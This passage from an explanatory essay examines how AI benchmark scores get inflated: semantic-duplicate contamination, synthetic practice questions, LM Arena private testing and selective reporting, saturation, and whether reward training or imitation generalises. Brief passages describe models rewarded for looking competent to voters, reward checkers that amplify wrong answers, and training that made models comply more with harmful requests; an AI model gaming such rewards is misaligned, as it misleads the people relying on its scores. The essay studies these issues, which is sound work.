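But Olmo 3 evidently learned from the reasoning in the worked solutions as well as from seeing the MuSR questions. After three passes over exact copies, it scored 87.1% when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the solutions and 82.5% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, had written them.

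### A few duplicates among ordinary examples

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates is an extreme case. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also trained three models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, replacing 500 of them in some runs with semantic duplicates or exact copies of MuSR questions. Each of the 125 seen questions had four duplicates or four copies. After ten passes over the data, the models' scores on the unseen questions were:

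| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised all three models' scores on unseen questions by 10 or 11 points. The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. Its two runs were level after five passes, and they later diverged partly because the model without duplicates got worse. That model finished at 51.0%, which is no better than guessing because each mystery has two suspects.

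Qwen3's results show that a model's score on seen questions can reveal little about how well it will do on unseen ones. Qwen3 scored 99.2% on seen questions when its training data included exact copies of them, and 73.6% when it included semantic duplicates. Measured against the run without duplicates, recall was 32.2 points with exact copies and 3.3 points with semantic duplicates. But the two versions did about equally well on unseen questions, and the small difference could be due to chance.

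Spiesberger and colleagues consider four duplicates per 10,000 examples realistic because they estimated that rate for MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' programming exercises. They found no duplicates for MuSR, so the experiment shows what would happen if murder mysteries with this structure were as common in training data as those exercises. That rate may be realistic for a popular benchmark, especially as developers now generate a lot of training data by rewording existing questions, but it is not typical of every test.

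### Synthetic practice questions

Developers can also have a model write new questions in the style of a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for training on a benchmark's own test questions and "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without seeing those questions.

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared the two under controlled conditions. They measured the effect with an Inflation Score. Let *B* be a model's score on the benchmark and *H* its score on a separate test of the same capability. Then

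inflation = (*B* − *H* with the extra training data) − (*B* − *H* without it).

Suppose a model scores 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the other test. After training on synthetic questions, it scores 70% and 55%. It gained 20 points on the benchmark but only 7 on the other test, so inflation is the difference, 13 points. Researchers measure inflation in schools the same way, except that they also divide by standard deviations.

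Thankaraj and colleagues found that synthetic questions resembling a benchmark could inflate scores as much as training on the test itself. A developer who excludes the test questions from training but includes thousands of generated imitations may therefore get an equally misleading score.

They then rewrote GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school word problems, as Factory-GSM, which gives the problems a new setting but keeps the same solution structure. In an invented example, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" becomes "A machine cuts 6 sheets into 12 brackets each and an inspector rejects 50 brackets. How many pass?" Both answers are 6 × 12 − 50 = 22.

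Models trained on the synthetic questions did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. This suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to the way GSM8K problems look. Such shortcuts are narrower than Ben's trick, which let him square 35 whatever the question was about.

Embeddings were not very good at identifying the training data responsible. Comparing gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's internal numbers during training, worked better but was still imperfect. If a practice question and a test question would change those numbers in the same direction, training on one should help with the other, even if the texts look different.

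Thankaraj and colleagues also found similar patterns in 46 models whose weights are public, so the problem probably exists outside the laboratory. When developers publish a model without its training data, as they often do, outsiders can see that its score looks inflated but cannot establish why.

### Checking with a related test

Removing leaked questions from the score can't solve this problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked question as wrong. That would remove the credit for Ana's memorised answers but barely lower Ben's score, because he can also answer the questions that weren't leaked.

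*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that keeping a test set private prevents only one cause of inflated scores. If the private questions come from the same source as published ones, training a model on imitations of the published questions can give it test-specific skill on both.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a related benchmark alongside each main one, chosen so that the model scores well above chance on it. If the main score rises and the related score doesn't, the gain is probably specific to the main benchmark. A related benchmark that is too easy would be no more useful than one that is too hard, since a model that already scores 98% on it has almost no room to improve.

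The related test also has to be one that nobody prepares for. HumanEval is a well-known benchmark, so developers have their own reasons to train for it. If they all began to report the same control test, it would become another target, and they would have to keep replacing it. This problem is worse for AI benchmarks than for NAEP, the usual audit test for American schools, because an AI developer can easily add practice questions for another benchmark to its training data.

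### Giving every model the same preparation

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) doubt that anyone can stop developers from preparing models for tests. They propose giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" uses "training on the test task" for any training that takes account of how people will test the model, such as adding question-and-answer text or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. The paper doesn't regard this as malpractice, and compares it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train.

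Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models that had been through only the first stage of training. To compare older and newer models that used different amounts of computing power, they fitted the equation

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*.

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to train it, *r* is the score from guessing and *c* marks the point where models begin to beat guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same computing power.

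That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same training material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each test. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

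Newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come largely from the question format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also looked at ARC and HellaSwag, which are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without giving it a list of options. Newer models had hardly any advantage on these tests. When the researchers rewrote the questions with four lettered options, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. When they removed the options from MMLU, the lead there almost disappeared.

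This is good evidence of a test-specific skill. The newer models were better at picking the letter of an answer than older ones trained with the same computing power, but they didn't seem to have more knowledge. Memorised questions can't easily explain a lead that appears or disappears depending on the format.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. If one pupil has taken a maths course and another hasn't, sending both on the course may close the gap between them, but that doesn't mean the first pupil had learned only test technique. Training on 600,000 maths problems may well teach a model some maths. Equal scores afterwards suggest that the newer models had already had more of this kind of training, but they don't show how widely those models could use what they had learned.

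Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without preparation, the benchmarks often ranked the models differently. The average agreement between two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relationship. After each model trained on practice material for each benchmark, agreement rose to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

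Much of the apparent variety in models' strengths may therefore come from differences in preparation. A company that plans to train a model further on its own data should probably look at the prepared ranking. Someone who will use the model as it is should look at ordinary scores instead, which Zhang and colleagues agree are still useful for this purpose.

The choice of training data can also distort benchmark results. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small model on 1,000 examples from different maths collections and found that its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one solved example. The model then answers each benchmark question many times and receives a reward when an answer matches its most common answer to that question.

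With this preparation, an average gap of 27 points between the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model and versions with extra maths training almost vanished. But DeepSeek's version kept a consistent lead, so its training on a stronger model's answers apparently taught it more than familiarity with the test. The base model also appears to have memorised many MATH-500 questions, so some of its improvement may come from reproducing answers from its training data.

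### Would covering every common task be enough?

Test-specific skill matters less if developers can train models for every task people commonly want done. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss this objection to their own work. A model that has practised every common kind of spreadsheet problem will be useful to an accountant, even if it can't solve a kind nobody has thought of. Perhaps language models are already so useful because they have very many narrow skills.

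Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a valid aim, but they argue that developers who follow it should say clearly that they have dropped the usual separation between training and test material, so that readers don't take a benchmark score as evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar problems. They add that even perfect coverage of known tasks may not be equivalent in practice to handling new ones.

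Rare steps that a model hasn't practised matter more as jobs get longer. Suppose a model has practised 95% of the steps that come up in office work. A job with only one step will usually be familiar, but a job with 20 independent steps has a 64% chance of including at least one unfamiliar step (1 − 0.95²⁰). Covering 99% of steps would reduce this to 18%.

The Apple experiment on choosing training documents gives the objection some support. Scores on ten other tests did not improve as the researchers increased the number of benchmarks they matched documents to from one to five, but rose steadily beyond five. At 39 benchmarks, the average on the ten tests was 60.9%, compared with 56.0% for unfiltered text and 52.3% for text chosen to resemble the code-sharing site GitHub.

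Separate tricks probably wouldn't carry over like this. But the ten tests were fairly conventional, mostly short questions about general knowledge, science or everyday situations. Broad preparation may carry over to another short quiz much more easily than to a week's work on an unfamiliar program.

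## Competition for rank among AI developers

A developer can overtake a rival without changing how it trains its models. It can test many versions of a model and release the one that scored highest, or run many benchmarks and publicise the ones where its model leads. Searching the training data for copied or imitated questions would not reveal either practice.

### How votes become a ranking

LM Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type any request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

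Simply counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It gives each language model a strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that A wins a vote between them is

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in two out of three. Then A is three times as strong as B and six times as strong as C, so it should beat C in six votes out of seven, even if no vote has compared the two.

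The site converts strengths into points, and every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes. The ratings are relative, so if every model improved by the same amount, the gaps between their ratings would stay the same.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the method works only if the votes are an unbiased sample, the questions stay similar over time, and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. But visitors' questions have changed a great deal. Russian questions, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Of the site's 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in votes, though the site listed only 47 as retired. A model that disappears keeps a rating it earned on older questions. When Singh and colleagues simulated a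 contest among four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order.

### Private testing

Singh and colleagues also found that the site let some developers test several unnamed versions of a model at once and make only one public. In early 2025, they counted no private versions from universities, ten from Google, and 27 from Meta, which released Llama 4 shortly afterwards. The counts are approximate because the researchers identified the developers by asking the unnamed models who had made them. Most of the team worked for Cohere, a competing developer that believed the site was showing its models too rarely.

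Private testing can raise a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating contains some random error and the highest is likely to be a lucky one.

Suppose 25 versions are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Each error has about a 97.3% chance of being below 1.92 standard errors, so the chance that all 25 are below it is 0.973²⁵, or about 50%. The luckiest version therefore has an even chance of scoring at least 1.92 standard errors too high. On average, its score is 1.97 standard errors too high.

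Singh and colleagues' own test gives an idea of what this means in points. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, which gives:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected error of the best, in standard errors | In rating points |
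|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

None of these versions has memorised anything or learned to suit the test. The gain is also small as a measure of quality, since a model with a 22-point lead should win only 53% of votes. But it can matter a lot for rank, as four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

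A developer's versions of a model differ in quality, and testing them helps it find a better one. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them.

Suppose the true ratings of 25 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 11. The version with the highest measured rating should score about 45 points above the average version. About 34 of those points would be real, and 10 or 11 would be luck. Much of the advantage of private testing may therefore come from releasing a model that voters really do prefer, though it is still unfair to developers who can't test as many versions.

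Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but in their summary of the same results they put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions. The site's operator, now called Arena, disputes the claim that testing before release can add 100 points or more.

The operator also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, which it said prevents developers from simply reporting their highest test result. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a developer can still look at the private scores before deciding which model to release. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the operator denies that submitting many versions automatically gives a developer an advantage.

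If the published rating includes the votes that the developer used to choose the winner, it also includes the luck that helped that version win. Counting only votes cast after the choice removes this luck and leaves only the real difference. With equal numbers of old and new votes, the expected error after testing 25 equally good versions would fall from 22 points to about 11.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many versions each developer can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers judge how much luck was involved, since a 22-point lead means less if it comes from the best of 25 results than if it comes from a single result.

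### Access to voters' questions

Developers who run their own models for the site can also collect every request those models receive, so they get more data when their models appear more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from either company took part in up to 34% of all votes, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, ever exceeded 3.3%.

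The operator objected to a claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues now report 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training is not. These add up to 38.6%, close to the operator's figure.

Old requests are useful to developers because people repeat themselves. Of the requests that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Developers can still use the rest to learn which subjects and kinds of answer are popular.

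To see how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on three different mixtures of examples. They tested each version on 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of a Llama model. They also gave each version the academic test MMLU:

| Share of training examples from the site | Wins against the Llama model | MMLU score |
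|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains are highly specific to the site. The training clearly helped with requests like those the site receives, but MMLU is a poor test of whether the improvement carries over to other settings, because a model can become better at explaining things or following instructions without knowing more chemistry. Votes from people using a different service would be a more direct test.

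### Llama 4

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. This confused users, because the model available to them did not seem better than some ranked below it. The likely reason, according to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". The leaderboard's operator said it had helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had many other developers.

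This problem differs from selecting a lucky score because users received a different version from the one that was rated. Even a perfectly accurate rating of the conversational version would have been a poor guide to the version they received.

The episode also shows what a developer can gain by making a model appeal to voters. Like training on people's preferences, the site partly rewards models for looking competent. Heiner gives the example of a model that answers "What time is it?" with bold text, emoji and several bulleted options. He also says Andrej Karpathy found that the site's ranking didn't match his own preferences and worried that developers were tuning their models for the site rather than improving them in general. Heiner's employer, Surge AI, runs a competing leaderboard on which professional writers judge the answers.

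### Choosing which scores to publicise

Developers also compete through the results they put in their announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 different benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

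Even the most popular benchmark, the maths competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter. A reader comparing two new models will therefore often find that their developers published results on different tests.

This variety makes it easy to look like the leader. Suppose two models are equally good and each has an even chance of coming out ahead on each of 20 benchmarks. If the results are independent, each model has a 99.4% chance of leading on at least five. Both developers can then publish accurate scores from five benchmarks on which their own model leads.

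Baack and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because they didn't see the results that developers left out. Some differences have innocent explanations. For example, a company releasing a programming model has little reason to highlight a test of medical images. The researchers also excluded technical reports and model cards, where developers often publish more complete results.

They found that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores. A developer may create a test because no existing one measures what its customers need, but it also chooses the tasks and sees the questions before anyone else.

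Developers seem to keep using a benchmark even when its quality is in doubt. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in release announcements came after this report. Once rivals publish scores on a well-known test, a developer that leaves out its own may seem to be admitting weakness.

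### When the leaders are too close to rank

If the leading models have nearly equal scores, a little luck or preparation can decide which comes first. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest it seems to allow. They studied 60 text benchmarks, using the scores of the top five models on each. If *s*₁ is the best score, *s*₅ the fifth-best and SE the standard error of the difference between them, their index is

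exp[−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²].

The saturation index is 1 if the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high saturation.

That result depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the best model gets 92% and the fifth-best 89% on a test with 10,000 questions. Counting these as 100 questions gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and an index of 0.59, which counts as moderate saturation. Using all 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.41 points, so the gap is more than seven standard errors and the index is practically zero.

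When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions in the saturation formula, the benchmarks' order from most to least saturated changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore a rough estimate. The formula also makes larger tests look less saturated when the gap between models is the same, which probably explains part of the link they found between test size and saturation.

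Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those under two years old (54.5% against 42.9%), but the trend with age could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that keeping questions private prevents saturation. However, just four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could only have detected a very large effect.

Saturation is sometimes good news, since if every pupil gets full marks on a fair spelling test, they have probably learned the words. But models can also get similar scores because the marking is faulty. Heiner describes a task whose checker accepted a phone number in only one format, which the instructions didn't specify. Two Anthropic models, Haiku and Fable, both scored 20%. By his account, Fable had the right number 80% of the time but often wrote it in a different format.

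### Why image rankings held up

The strongest evidence that a ranking can stay reliable under competition comes from image recognition. In the 2010s, researchers competed for years on two public tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where models name what a picture shows. They repeatedly adjusted their models after seeing the test scores, so many people expected the leading models to be fitted too closely to those particular pictures.

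Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by making new versions of both tests. They took pictures from the same sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. Some of the results were:

| Test | Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
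| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new pictures. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed.

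The better models also lost less accuracy on the new test. On CIFAR-10, each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. The best model beat the random-features model by 12.8 points on the original test and 22.4 points on the new one. That lead should have shrunk if years of competition had only fitted models more closely to the original pictures.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new ImageNet pictures were slightly harder than the originals. When they used only the easiest new pictures, the models scored almost as well as they had on the originals. So the drop in scores on the new pictures needn't mean that the original scores were inflated.

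Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 contests on the website Kaggle to avoid the problem of one test being harder than another (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*). Contestants see their scores on one part of a test throughout the contest, and a hidden part decides the winner. Kaggle normally divides the questions at random, so neither part should be much harder. Each contest had at least 1,000 entries, and one had more than 35,000.

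The visible and hidden scores were usually very close. Even the best entries typically showed less than one percentage point of apparent overfitting to the visible questions. Most of the exceptions had very small tests or improperly divided questions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) likewise found that the two scores generally rise and fall together, though both can vary considerably.

These results are consistent with the error expected from picking the highest of many scores. ImageNet's original test set for comparing models has 50,000 pictures. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error is about 0.18 percentage points, so the best of 25 equally good models should score only about 0.35 points too high. AIME 2025 has 30 questions. If a model has an independent 80% chance on each, the standard error of a single run is 7.3 points, and the best of 25 runs should score about 14 points too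 high, though averaging many runs reduces this error.

Neither 2019 study used a different kind of test as an audit. The hidden Kaggle questions came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they would have exposed memorised answers like Ana's but not a test-specific skill like Ben's.

### When unequal preparation breaks a ranking

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, describes broader evidence in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on other image tests. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset called ImageNot and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. Hardt concludes that benchmarks of that period were much more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how accurate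 they would be elsewhere.

He doesn't extend this confidence to language models. Every design in the ImageNot comparison learned from the same pictures, but language model developers each choose their own training data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test".

Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a model's general ability and a bonus from preparing for that test. The ranking is wrong whenever the weaker model's advantage in preparation is larger than its disadvantage in ability. For example, say model A has an ability of 70 and model B has 66. If both get a bonus of 10, they score 80 and 76. Both scores are too high, but A still leads. If A gets a bonus of 2 and B gets 9, they score 72 and 75, and B leads.

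Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that much of newer models' apparent lead disappeared after all the models received the same preparation. Zhang and colleagues also prepared every model in the same way, and found that model rankings then differed less between benchmarks.

Rankings that combine several benchmarks have another weakness, which would remain even if every model had the same preparation. Hardt notes that adding weak models to some popular rankings of this kind can change the order of the leaders. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each model's places on three tests, and the lowest total wins. Model A comes first on one test and second on the other two, for a total of 5. Model B comes second on the first test and first on the others, for a total of 4, so it leads. Then two new models are added that finish between A and B on the first test and behind both on the others. A's total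 is still 5, but B drops to fourth place on the first test, so its total rises to 6 and A takes the lead.

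## What models learn when correct answers are rewarded

Rewarding a model for correct answers is more like holding a student to a mastery standard than ranking students against each other. If models resemble students, those trained this way should learn methods that carry over to new problems. Researchers have tested this by comparing them with models trained to copy worked solutions.

### From an attempt to a change in the model

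Reinforcement learning on checkable answers repeats four steps. First, the model generates several solutions, often eight, to a question such as 35 × 37. The solutions differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. Second, a checker scores each solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, it runs the code on a set of tests instead. Third, the training program compares each solution's score with the others. Fourth, it adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the text of the better solutions slightly more probable and the text of the worse ones slightly less probable.

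A common rule for comparing the attempts is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It gives each attempt the score

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are right, each right attempt scores 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The rule therefore gives the largest scores, positive or negative, to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

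This compares the model only with itself. The scores would not change even if another model could solve the question every time. As the model improves, its average rises, and a right answer scores lower.

Every part of an attempt gets the same score, so a solution with two errors that cancel out scores as high as a sound one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that this rule amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

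### Copying solutions or earning rewards

Developers can instead train a model to predict worked solutions piece by piece, using the same penalty, −ln *p*, as in the first pass over text. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation for short.

There is a theoretical reason to expect imitation to carry over less well. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, note that a problem usually has many acceptable solutions. If 1,024 are equally good, picking out the one in the training data takes 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and none of those bits help the model to be right. A reward for correctness is the same for all 1,024. But a worked solution shows the model every step, whereas a reward of 0 doesn't show where the model went wrong.

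The best-known experiment supports the theory. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and "east", then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The researchers also tried versions in which the model saw pictures instead of text descriptions. With the changed rules, the results were:

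| Task | Before either training | After reward training | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. Both kinds of training used the same amount of computing power.

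These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Even after reward training, the model failed at least 85% of the card games with new rules. Reward training also started from a model that had already been through some imitation training. Without that imitation, every attempt at reward training on the text version of the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't use. With too much imitation, reward training couldn't restore performance on new rules. The gain also depended on how many times the checker reported the model's mistakes and let it try again. Reward training added 6 percentage points on the new card rules with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.5 with one round.

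### When imitation carries over

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models that had learned by imitation to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" did badly when instructed to write 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions but counted the old words as correct. The models did about as well as on the original puzzles. They could still solve Sokoban, but they ignored the part of the instructions that had never varied in training. When the researchers used random words for the four moves in each training example, the models learned to follow the instructions and could handle move names they had never seen.

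For harder puzzles, such as larger grids or five cards instead of four, the models needed examples with the reasoning written out as well as varied instructions. With both, imitation matched or beat reward training. But the written reasoning came from a model that had been trained with rewards on the same games. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a general method by copying, but it doesn't show that developers could have done without rewards.

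The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model on about 20,000 maths solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass, the model was much better at maths but had gained little on some other subjects and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that imitating maths solutions doesn't improve a model's other skills.

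Repetition seems to have helped. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. If repetition had mainly led the model to memorise solutions, the larger set should have given the higher score.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model on solutions to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Its science score rose by 9 points, although the game contains no science. The researchers think the model learned habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but improved little. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

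In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the comparison turns on how much each method had to learn from. Reward training gave the model eight attempts per maths question, whereas imitation typically gets one solution. Hou and colleagues matched the two in stages:

- With one correct solution per question, about 15,000 in all, imitation did as well as reward training on maths but worse on other reasoning tests.
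- With as many correct solutions as reward training had produced, about 39,000, it nearly caught up on the other tests.
- With as many attempts in total, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it drew level.

Imitation did better than reward training when 90% of these attempts came from a reward-trained model and 10% from a larger model. Hou and colleagues think larger collections helped because they contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. As in Lin's experiment, the best examples to copy came mostly from a reward-trained model.

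### Answers in the right place

Some of these comparisons may measure where a model writes its answer. Many scoring programs look for the final answer in a marked box and mark the answer wrong if it isn't there. Reward training teaches a model to use the box, because an answer outside it gets no reward.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) gave four seven-billion-parameter models multiple-choice tests in subjects other than maths, before and after they were trained with rewards on maths. Scoring programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 percentage points. Lyu then rescored the same answers with a program that also accepts answers stated in ordinary text, such as "The correct answer is B", and the gain fell to 4.0 points. So 82% of the original gain came from a change in answer format. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%. In a 32-billion-parameter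 model trained by another method, almost none of the gain came from format.

I suspect format also affects Hou's results. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing should give roughly 10%, the model scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reward training, and 1.1% after imitating the larger model. The last score is so far below guessing that the scoring program probably missed many of the model's answers.

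A related test may not expose this kind of gain, because the habit of putting the answer in a box helps on every test that a program marks in the same way. It would expose Ben's trick for squaring numbers, which fails as soon as the questions change.

### Random rewards

In 2025, several teams found that rewards could raise a model's score even when they were unrelated to the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were accurate. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 13.8 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The same methods often failed with models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

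Random rewards carry no information about maths, so they must have brought out something the model already had. They can do this because the training rule has a limit: it stops adjusting a piece of text once its probability has moved too far in one step, typically by 20%. With random rewards, the pushes up and down would otherwise cancel out, but the limit leaves a slight pull back towards the starting probability. A piece with a probability of 0.5 can drift past either limit, 0.4 or 0.6, so it gets pulled back from both sides. For a piece at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The piece can therefore only be pulled up, which makes text the model already tended to write even more likely.

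Shao and colleagues think the model's habit of writing solutions as computer code, without running it, was what mattered. The share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, think memory mattered instead. They found that the model could often complete MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60%. It also answered 53.6% of these cut-off questions correctly, but only 2.0% on a newer test.

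To avoid leaked questions, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, such as 45² − (94/6) / (76/4 / (19/5) − 35³) + 81². Accurate rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable improvement, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination caused the earlier gains.

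This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach maths, but weaker evidence about why they raised the MATH-500 score. Besides being new, the problems differ from competition questions in that they are long calculations with awkward decimals, and the researchers gave partial credit for answers that were close. A habit of writing code might help with competition questions but not with these.

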